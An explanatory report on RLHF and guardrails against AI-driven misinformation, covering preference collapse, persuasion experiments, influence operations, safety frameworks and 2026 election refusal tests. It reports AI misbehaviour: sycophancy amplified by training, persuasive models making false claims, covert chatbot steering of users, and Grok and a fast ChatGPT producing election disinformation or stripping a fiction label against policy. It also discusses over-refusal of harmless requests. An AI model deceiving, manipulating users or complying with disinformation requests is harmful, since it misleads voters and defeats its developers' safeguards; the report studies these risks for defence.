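# Guardrails against using feedback-trained AI models for misinformation, oppression and prejudice

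## What feedback training does, and where guardrails can be placed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that human raters prefer. The model first learns from a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Developers call everything they do to the model after that stage post-training. RLHF became famous as the step that turned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT, and *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) still describes it as a central method for steering language models.

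Researchers call a model aligned when post-training has made it follow the intentions of its developer and users, whether or not those intentions are good. Unless something stops it, an aligned model can draft propaganda as fluently as a public-health leaflet. It can also repeat prejudices it learned from its training text or from the raters.

A guardrail is any measure meant to stop or limit harmful use or output. It can be part of the model (a refusal), the product around it, a contract, a social media platform's rules or the law. Engineers often use the word more narrowly. *Position* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that checks a model's inputs or outputs and triggers action to reduce their risk.

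### Raters, a reward model and a penalty

InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model, is the classic example of feedback training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score predicting how much the raters would like the answer. Finally, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored these answers, and the training algorithm adjusted the language model toward higher scores.

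Comparisons thus replace the marks out of ten that trainers might have used. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this replacement the central move of the method. Christiano and colleagues made it in 2017, when they used human comparisons to train programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots.

To get from choices to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. For two answers A and B with scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater picks A is

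$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten to both changes nothing. If 80% of raters prefer A to B, the odds are 4 to 1, and the gap r(A) − r(B) has to be ln 4, or about 1.39. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to maximize the probability that the formula gives to the raters' actual choices.

The language model does not simply chase the score. Training maximises

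$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \beta \cdot D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this step. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, measures how far the two have drifted apart in the answers they tend to give, and β sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, fitted to a limited set of answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without it, training can collapse onto a narrow band of answers that score well by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

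### How a majority turns into near-unanimity

This objective has an exact solution. The best possible model gives each answer y a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

that is, its starting probability times a factor that grows with its score. In the example, where the gap is ln 4, the final odds of A against B are the starting odds times 4 to the power 1/β.

If a model starts out equally likely to give either answer, then with β = 1 the odds come to 4 to 1, so it gives answer A 80% of the time, matching the raters. With β = 0.5 the odds are 4², or 16 to 1, and the split becomes about 94 to 6. The raters' views haven't changed, so the model's answers now make the majority look much larger than it is.

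Developers usually set β far lower than that. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.1. At β = 0.1 the odds are over a million to one, so the view of the 80% takes up 99.9999% of the output. The same holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. When Slocum and colleagues had a DPO-trained model write a hundred short stories about a doctor and a relative, it kept giving the doctor the same name and gender.

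*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by another route and calls the extreme case "preference collapse". It traces the problem to the starting model. Even at β = 1, the output matches the raters' preferences only if the starting model gave both answers equally often. Suppose it gave A once and B 99 times in every 100 answers. If raters favour A by 4 to 1, training moves the odds of A only from 1 to 99 to 4 to 99, so the finished model gives A, the answer most people wanted, about 4% of the time. A flawless reward model would not help, because the problem comes from the penalty that ties the new model to the old one.

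The formulas describe the point training heads for, and developers often stop before reaching it, so 99.9999% is a limit, not a measurement. Xiao and colleagues argue that stopping early softens the effect without removing it, because the target itself is skewed. They also cite Santurkar and colleagues, who found in 2023 that models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion. Xiao and colleagues' own experiment is harder to interpret. They sampled pairs of answers from two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the starting model very often favoured one answer almost totally, while the reward model was much less lopsided. They suspected answer length, since each added word makes a text less probable. If so, a good part of the imbalance they measured comes from length and phrasing, and is weak evidence about minority opinions.

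Both teams proposed fixes. Xiao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a bonus for variety, which in theory reproduces the raters' proportions exactly. The unrestricted bonus made the smaller model write gibberish, so they limited it to answers that were already fairly likely under the starting model. That version brought the models 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's preferences than standard RLHF did. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two parts that can be adjusted separately, one for variety and one for closeness to the starting model. One setting restores proportional representation, but quality began to fall before that point, and intermediate settings gave the best results.

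They also offer a reason not to want exact proportions everywhere. Raters disagree through carelessness as well as conviction, and where the disagreement is noise, leaning toward the majority reduces it. But the Bradley-Terry formula gives an 80/20 split the same reward gap whether one rater in five holds a considered minority view or every rater slips one time in five. Amplifying the majority may do some good on a question of fact, but on a contested question of values it nearly eliminates the views of a fifth of the raters.

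The same arithmetic applies to any trait of an answer, not just the opinions it expresses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies it to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. Training strengthens this habit when sycophantic answers score higher, especially among the highest-scoring answers. For a given reward gap, the shift is largest where the starting model was about equally likely to agree with the user or correct them. If correcting the user reliably scores higher, the habit does not grow.

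### Obedience and its users

Raters mostly reward answers that do what the prompt asks. The score depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on who is asking or where the text will go afterwards. The InstructGPT contractors could not see that context either.

Feedback training made InstructGPT far more obliging than GPT-3. Contractors preferred its answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time, and they preferred even a version with a hundredth of the parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when instructed to produce toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues thought perhaps the greatest limitation of their models was that in most cases they followed instructions even when harm could result. They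 warned that better instruction-following would make it easier to produce convincing misinformation and abuse.

That was partly a choice. During training, the contractors prioritized helpfulness to the user, even for potentially harmful requests, although in the final evaluations the team asked them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness. The same method can teach a model to refuse harmful requests, because the model is rewarded for refusing if raters prefer refusals to harmful answers. Ouyang and colleagues noted this but left it for later work because harm depends on context. For example, someone may need toxic sentences to train a toxicity detector. InstructGPT is long obsolete and refusal training is now routine, but it is still difficult to account for context when deciding what a model should refuse.

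A few months before, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic had defined an aligned model as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. They counted polite refusal of dangerous requests as part of harmlessness. But they pointed out that alignment techniques work for any choice of values, so someone could use them to build capable systems for "misinformation, censorship, or oppression", and could twist the meaning of words like "harmless" to cover it. They added that the choice of who gives the feedback has broad implications.

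A government that controls the feedback is a worse problem than a dishonest customer using an obedient model, because a developer can turn a customer away. If a government hires the raters and has them mark down every criticism of it, RLHF works as designed and trains the model to refuse to criticize the government. The refusals themselves then become a tool of oppression.

### Liu's warning of 2023

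In *Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, written soon after ChatGPT appeared, Liu (2023) cited Askell and colleagues and warned that without guardrails people could misuse RLHF to spread misinformation, oppress others or perpetuate prejudice. She still expected the method to do more good than harm, including against misinformation, because InstructGPT had been more truthful than GPT-3.

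She gave three reasons for concern about disinformation, meaning falsehoods spread on purpose. People working with such models can write and revise messages faster, so a campaign gets more done. Models with a better grasp of human behaviour and values could help propagandists research their targets, imitate real people, tailor messages and find the weak points in a society. And simply knowing that AI can do this may reduce public trust, which adds to the cynicism that helps disinformation succeed.

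Liu drew these arguments largely from earlier reports on language models in general and tested none of them. The point about speed looks the most solid, since it follows almost directly from the fact that models follow instructions. The point about human behaviour goes further than the InstructGPT work can support, because a reward model fitted to the rankings of 40 contractors captures what those contractors liked, which is very different from information about a foreign electorate. People can lose trust without any AI campaign if they believe there might be one, which makes this loss awkward to fight with warnings that may encourage the same belief.

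Liu based her remedies on the observation that a disinformation campaign needs management, money and distribution as well as writing. She therefore thought the best place to act might be the financial and technical infrastructure through which campaigns spread, though she noted that whoever controls it may gain outsized power over how RLHF develops. She also wanted governments and companies to share intelligence to detect campaigns early, researchers to adopt formal guidelines on misuse, news outlets to find ways of reporting disinformation without amplifying it, and the public to receive better education in media and in what AI can do. She proposed no specific remedy for oppression, although she had named it in her warning.

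### Prejudice that nobody asked for

People produce propaganda and carry out repression deliberately, but prejudice often arises without anyone intending it. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) distinguishes malicious use from biased or toxic output and from inaccuracy. The distinction matters for guardrails. The natural defence against a malicious request is for the model to refuse it, and a company can also look for suspicious accounts. Neither defence helps if a manager asks a model to summarise job applications and the summaries favour some groups over others, because the request is legitimate and the manager has done nothing to justify a ban.

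Such prejudice can enter through the original training text, through the raters, or through the amplification described above. Early evidence suggested that RLHF did little about prejudice from the training text. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on pairs of sentences designed to reveal stereotypes, and found it no less biased than GPT-3. When they told the model to be respectful, its measured bias went up. That increase is hard to interpret, because the model had become more certain of its choices whether or not they were stereotyped. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) similarly reports that the gender biases of RLHF models correlated very strongly with those of the underlying models. The paper raises the worry that training might align models only "on the surface". Later work addressed this worry directly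 by studying covert bias, which is prejudice in the decisions of models that disavow it when asked.

Liu was more hopeful, and thought that a diverse set of raters could counterbalance old biases in the data. InstructGPT left room for improvement, as its raters were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but most comparisons went to a single rater to save money, which hides disagreement.

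But recruiting more widely may achieve little if training then discards the minority's preferences. Suppose a developer broadens the pool until a fifth of the raters object to a stereotyped answer that the rest prefer. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and β = 0.1, the formula implies that after training it will still give the stereotyped one 99.9999% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, the judgments of raters from that group should count more heavily. Someone must then decide which groups get extra weight and how much, and a developer might put these questions to the public.

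Ji and colleagues list four points at which developers try to control output: the original training data, further training on chosen examples, RLHF or a variant in which a model judges answers against written principles, and filters on inputs and outputs. None of these fully prevents prejudice. Filtering the training data for abuse can also remove dialects, or writing by and about minorities. An output filter can catch a slur but miss an unfair ranking of job applicants, because the ranking may contain no offensive words.

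### Four places to interrupt a campaign

Defenders can act against deliberate propaganda at more points, most of them outside the model. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) mapped these points in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, after a 2021 workshop with 30 experts on AI, disinformation and policy. An influence operation is an organised and usually covert effort to shape opinion in a target population. A propagandist needs four things to run one with a language model, and defenders can step in at four corresponding stages. The table gives one of the proposed guardrails for each stage.

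| Stage | What the propagandist needs | A proposed guardrail | Who could impose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model construction | A model that writes realistic text | Controls on specialised AI chips | Governments |
| Model access | Reliable use of such a model | Stricter limits on who may use it, for what and how much | AI providers |
| Content dissemination | A way to spread the text | Joint work to trace suspicious posts back to a model | Social media platforms together with AI providers |
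| Belief formation | An audience open to influence | Media literacy campaigns | Schools, public bodies and other institutions |

Goldstein and colleagues asked whether each measure was technically possible, whether anyone would carry it out, what damage it might cause and how much it would help. They found no "silver bullet". The United States had already restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, but such controls also hit industries with no interest in propaganda. These controls work least well against governments, which are often the most effective propagandists and the best placed to get round them. Developers could instead build models that stick closer to the facts. That would reduce falsehoods, but a campaign can also mislead with true statements, and a more accurate model might even make it more persuasive.

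The most direct guardrail a company can adopt is to limit access to its models. Ouyang and colleagues had already set out the main ways to do this for models that customers use over the internet: permit only certain uses, monitor for abuse, cut off abusers and cap the volume of text. But each provider has a commercial incentive to be less strict than its rivals, and OpenAI itself had by then replaced its review of customers' stated purposes with a faster, more automated sign-up. The limits also become much less effective once an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, run and alter, is good enough for the job. Where the limits do work, a few companies decide what everyone else may do with the technology.

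Tracing posts requires platforms and AI providers to cooperate, because short texts carry too few statistical clues for a platform to identify machine writing by itself. A provider that stores its model's outputs can check a suspicious post against them, and one match may expose a whole network of accounts. This method doesn't cover encrypted messaging or platforms that decline to take part. Media literacy campaigns work against both human and machine propaganda, and any institution can start one on its own. But if they overstate the danger, people may learn to dismiss whatever they disagree with as the work of a bot, which is the cynicism Liu feared.

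The scheme fits propaganda better than it fits other kinds of oppression. A security service that uses a model to read citizens' messages needs no platform or audience, so guardrails can constrain it only at the first two stages, and a state that trains its own model avoids those at the second. Goldstein and colleagues named the institutions that could impose each measure, but left open whether those institutions would do so voluntarily or whether regulators should compel them.

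## Models trained to persuade: the experiments of 2025

A guardrail against propaganda is worthwhile only if language models can change people's minds. Both Liu and Goldstein's group argued in 2023 that obedient models would help propagandists, but neither measured how much. By December 2025, two teams had published large experiments on the question, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*.

The *Science* study came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and several universities. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults rate a political statement from 0 to 100, discuss it with a language model that argued for one side, and rate it again. The three experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The team measured the effect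 of a conversation as the gap between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. For the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the gap was 11.8 points.

Much of the effect occurs without a conversation. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved readers 6.1 points, about two thirds as far as a chat with the same model. When the team followed up with participants a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o chat remained.

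### Training counted for more than size

Developers keep building larger models, so it matters whether persuasiveness grows with size. It does, but other changes often added more.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in the original training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| A reward model choosing the replies of open-weight models | 2.3 |
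| A reward model choosing the replies of commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training open-weight models to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal details about the participant | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the researchers attributed the 3.5-point difference between them to post-training, though they could not see what OpenAI had changed. They estimated that even a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points.

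Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations. It predicted how far a reply would shift the listener's belief, unlike the reward model in ordinary RLHF. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted shift. The language model itself stayed the same.

Hackenburg and colleagues reported in the preprint that a reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The team concluded that people with little computing power could build persuasive systems and bypass the safeguards on commercial models. But the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so anyone using the method without OpenAI's help would need another model to do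 the scoring.

Commercial models gained less, possibly because their 12 replies were too similar for the choice among them to matter. This explanation would fit the fact that feedback training tends to make a model's answers less varied.

Liu had worried about propagandists who tailor messages to their targets. The experiments are reassuring on this, since tailoring never added more than a point, even when the team trained models on participants' demographics and politics.

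### More claims, and more false ones

Telling the model to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive than seven other instructions did. Two techniques that human campaigners use, framing an issue in terms of the listener's values and encouraging people to talk about their own experiences, worked less well than just telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

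A model with web search rated 81% of the claims accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But the models were less accurate where they were more persuasive. Telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. That version's share of accurate claims was also about 12.5 percentage points lower than the older version's. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the open-weight models' accuracy by about two percentage points.

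The falsehoods look more like a by-product of the models' persuasiveness than its cause. When the team told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Developers might therefore be able to make a model more accurate without making it less persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the best model, instruction, training and personal details could shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in such conversations would be inaccurate.

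In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether models could shift people's preferences between candidates, a choice on which many voters have already made up their minds. They assigned people at random to talk with a model that favoured one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election. The conversations produced larger shifts than video advertisements usually do. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that more than 2,000 people took part in the US experiment, and that after about six minutes the pro-Harris model had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris.

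Telling the models to be truthful did not solve the accuracy problem here either. Nature Asia (2025) quotes a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who warn that gaps in models' knowledge can lead them to spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when they are told to be truthful. The participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the result may not carry over to a real campaign.

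### Debaters, canvassers and petitions

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with elite debaters and professional canvassers. They recruited 56 debaters, four of them world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them for research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The models still beat the debaters by 4.6 points, and they beat the canvassers by 5.9 points. In a further experiment, participants could keep a £1 bonus or give any part of it to Save the Children. Those who talked to a model gave about 21 pence more on average than a control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

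Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI for about eight hours, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The models normally wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

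Whether listeners thought a partner had lied had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were false. Five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

People who change their opinion may not act on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked UK participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, talking to a model raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures, and appealing to facts about the issue produced the fewest. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed. A model may therefore be as useful to a propagandist for mobilising supporters as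 for converting opponents, though signing a petition takes little effort.

The role of facts is also disputed. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) links larger shifts in opinion to calls for action, but finds no such link for explicit sources and numbers. This evidence is correlational, whereas Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues randomly assigned the instruction to use facts. Their experiment is better evidence that the instruction works, but it doesn't show which part of the resulting conversation persuades people.

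### The sceptics' case

All these participants were paid for their attention. Before any of these experiments, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) had argued in *Misinformation reloaded* that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. In their view, demand and distribution limit misinformation more than supply does. People who want false stories can already find plenty, and everyone else seldom sees them, so producing more changes little. In a summary, the Oxford Internet Institute adds that generative AI leaves the infrastructure for targeting messages largely unchanged, and that most people ignore targeted messages.

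Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the 2024 elections and found that AI had not had the large effects others had predicted. Traditional sources of influence had mattered more. One year of elections is weak evidence about later models, but it does count against the more dramatic forecasts.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DCWeekly.org, a propaganda site with ties to Russia, before and after its operators adopted AI tools. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, the team examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that the site had doubled its output without becoming less persuasive. This is good evidence that AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce. It doesn't refute the sceptics, because the site's readership may not have grown as much as its output.

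*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) is the best test so far of persuasion in everyday use. The researchers built a chatbot and paid registered voters in three US states to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to groups. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally over the next eight weeks. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly argued against their view.

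Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The researchers estimated that, in votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion made a difference of 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation made a difference of 21 points.

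Part of the reason is that the chatbot had few openings. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it do so, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances. But rarity can't fully explain the result, because Velez and colleagues estimated that people who did receive an argument moved only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth as much as after the open conversation. Passing remarks are probably a weak form of persuasion, since the hidden arguments ran to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

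Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it. A company that made its chatbot push harder would risk losing more users.

This supports the sceptics on distribution, but not their 2023 claim that there was no proof AI would produce more persuasive content. Simon has since changed his position on that point. His September 2026 article, which Velez and colleagues cite, is titled *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*.

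### The reply: personas that go to their audience

Velez and colleagues tested one danger, that of a company secretly steering its users. They gave the chatbot restrained instructions and did not train it specifically to persuade. They acknowledge that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

A propagandist can also join existing discussions on social media instead of waiting for someone to bring up politics with a chatbot. One operator could run many AI personas, each with its own history and voice, and have them agree with one another and drop whatever gets no response. Together, the personas could make a fringe view look popular, which no single conversation can do.

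*Beyond Spam Bots*, from the strategic communications research centre NATO StratCom COE, describes such systems, which would read public sentiment in real time and adjust their own tactics with little human oversight. The centre concludes that defenders must learn to counter adaptive systems as well as individual messages. An investigator at the detection firm Alethea told Axios that generative AI already lets many more firms sell influence operations (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025). Axios also reported that three US agencies had cut the offices that shared information about foreign operations with companies.

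The experiment with the debaters gives a rough idea of what one persona could do. To pass as a person, it would have to write at human length and speed, which would remove the advantage that let models beat the champions. It would still argue as well as a coached champion, and its operator could run thousands. But nobody in these studies measured how such a group affects opinion on a real platform, where the personas would also have to get past the platform's checks and hold people's attention. In principle, the argument answers the sceptics' point about distribution, but the evidence from real audiences still mostly supports the sceptics.

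### What OpenAI and the EU test for

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's policy for tracking AI abilities that could cause severe harm. The 2023 trial version graded models from low to critical risk in four areas: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), came out in April and covers three areas, which do not include persuasion.

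In a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, OpenAI said that many of the problems needed solutions at a "systemic or societal level". It pointed to its work on standards and state laws for provenance data, which shows where content came from. It also said that persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists the criteria: a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. According to I-COM's *OpenAI*, the company would instead rely on terms of service that restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and look for violations after release.

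Some of this reasoning holds up. An effect that falls from 12.9 points to 1.9 within months is largely reversible, but an election result is not, and a campaign only needs the effect to last until polling day. The experiments also show that persuasion is quite measurable. Mowshowitz accepted that the harms OpenAI had in mind were ordinary and reversible, but doubted they would stay that way as models improved.

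Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also objected that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, those given further training for a particular purpose (Fortune, 2025). The Hackenburg results make his objection more serious, since further training can make a model considerably more persuasive without making it larger.

The European Union took the opposite approach three months later. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers following its safety chapter must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, decide whether it is acceptable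 and, if not, reduce it and assess the model again. ALLAI (2025) notes that they must also write scenarios of how each harm might come about. The code is voluntary, and the safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

OpenAI's 2025 framework does not call for a persuasion test before release, so the company could release a model like the newer GPT-4o without knowing how much more persuasive it was than the older version. A developer that follows the EU code has to assess manipulation before release, and an experiment like Hackenburg's would reveal the increase. But the developer itself judges whether the result is acceptable.

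OpenAI could use its terms of service against a customer who openly runs a campaign through its products, but neither those terms nor the EU code would cover someone who runs a small Llama model with a home-made reward model. A propagandist may not need the extra training either. In a separate test by Velez and colleagues, one open conversation with DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, moved opinion on basic income by 0.56 standard deviations. Provenance data might help a platform trace AI text, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

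A company that secretly steers its users is unlikely to report itself under either system. Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits, in which outsiders regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers have become more political. Such audits could work without the company's cooperation, because hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in what the chatbot writes.

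## Refusals tested before the 2026 US midterm elections

A refusal prevents a harmful answer, while audits and terms of service apply after a model has answered. Before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, several teams tested whether chatbots and image generators would refuse to help with election falsehoods, and whether chatbots would repeat falsehoods that others had put online.

### How a product comes to refuse

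Users usually can't tell whether a chatbot declined a request because of its training, its developer's instructions, or a separate filter that blocked the exchange.

The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with polite refusals, which it learns to imitate. RLHF then makes refusals more likely wherever raters prefer them. Because refusing is a learned tendency, the model may refuse a request in one wording and grant it in another. The training examples also have to include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a teacher's question about how propaganda works, or the model starts refusing those too.

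Developers give a model standing instructions through the system prompt, a text it reads before the user's message. A company can rewrite this prompt in minutes, so it is useful for fixing a problem found a week before an election. But it covers only what its writers thought of, and another business that builds a product on the model usually writes its own system prompt.

Filters are separate programs that score a request before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user, and block anything that scores above a threshold. Setting the threshold is difficult because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in a thousand is an attempt to make fake election material, and a filter blocks 95% of those but also wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it blocks 950 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of its blocks are mistakes.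 Raising the threshold would reduce those mistakes but let more harmful requests through.

### False claims in text

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested finished products between February and August 2026 for its study *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?* Testing finished products shows what users would get, but not which of the mechanisms was responsible. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) lists the six chatbots in the text tests as ChatGPT-4o, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Sonar, from the search company Perplexity.

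*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how testers posed as people who already believed in election conspiracies. They used the biographies and social media feeds of real election deniers to write claims about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and voting by noncitizens. All six chatbots rejected the claims, even when the testers pressed them.

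Lawrence Norden, one of the study's seven authors, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that this surprised him. He had expected the chatbots to put sycophancy ahead of accuracy. They did flatter the supposed believers, often praising their patriotism and sympathising with their suspicions, but then they presented the facts. Norden thinks this gentle approach may change more minds than a blunt correction would.

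The details were less reliable than the verdicts. One response in three had a factual error, one in three had a broken link or misleading citation, and half had at least one of these faults. Claude, for example, correctly rejected the idea that someone could rig an election by bribing a single election worker, but added that ballots are only counted when party observers are present, which no state requires. Such errors could give a suspicious user a reason to dismiss the whole answer.

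Many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had removed. Norden raised the harder problem of what chatbots should do if an agency they treat as reliable begins to publish false information about elections, but he had no answer. A developer would then have to decide whether its product should keep treating official sources as authoritative.

He was fairly optimistic that the chatbots would cope with new conspiracy theories, because these tend to reuse old themes, such as stuffed ballot boxes and late-night ballot dumps, and there is plenty of reliable writing about those. False stories about particular candidates are harder for chatbots to handle, as the Texas Senate race would show in October.

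### Every tool made convincing fakes

Every tool the team tested for pictures, video and audio produced convincing false content. The results included an AI-generated person stuffing a drop box with mail ballots, a forged government memo that put the number of ineligible voters in the millions, and an invented raid on people registering voters. Norden told Hendrix that the tools often added persuasive details nobody had asked for, such as government seals and real officials. Most chatbots also failed to recognise AI-made images, including their own.

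Most of the chatbots refused to help produce such material in bulk. Grok complied, with the explanation that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities. Norden suspects that this explanation came from Grok's system prompt, which its developer publishes and which named other prohibited activities but not election disinformation. In later runs Grok still produced the material but no longer gave this explanation. If Norden is right, Grok used the gap in its instructions to justify complying, but the gap did not cause it to comply, and adding a line about elections might not have been enough to make it refuse.

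Refusals were often partial. When the team asked for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, the tool from Runway, a video and image company, drew the scene with ordinary mail instead of ballots. Ahmed found this substitution easy to reverse and argues that an outright refusal may sometimes be better.

Refusals also differed between fast and slow versions of the same chatbot. Many products have a fast mode that answers almost at once and a slower one, often for paying customers, that works through the request first. In the first round, the slower version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a label marking it as fictional, and it refused to remove the label. The fast version removed it, which violated OpenAI's policy. The slower version may have done better because it could consider what the memo was for, though the two versions may also have been trained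 differently.

The finding that every tool produced fakes is compatible with very different refusal rates. A tool that refuses 95% of such requests still has a 64% chance of granting at least one of 20 requests. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) measured the rate directly in an earlier test, *Fake Image Factories*. Before the 2024 election, it gave 40 prompts to Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator, and got election disinformation in 41% of cases. The two groups counted different things, so their results do not show whether safeguards have weakened since then.

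Greene et al. (2025) report that OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates on the two main presidential tickets in the month before the 2024 vote. The company's figure leaves out the number of requests that succeeded, so nobody can use it to calculate how well the safeguard worked.

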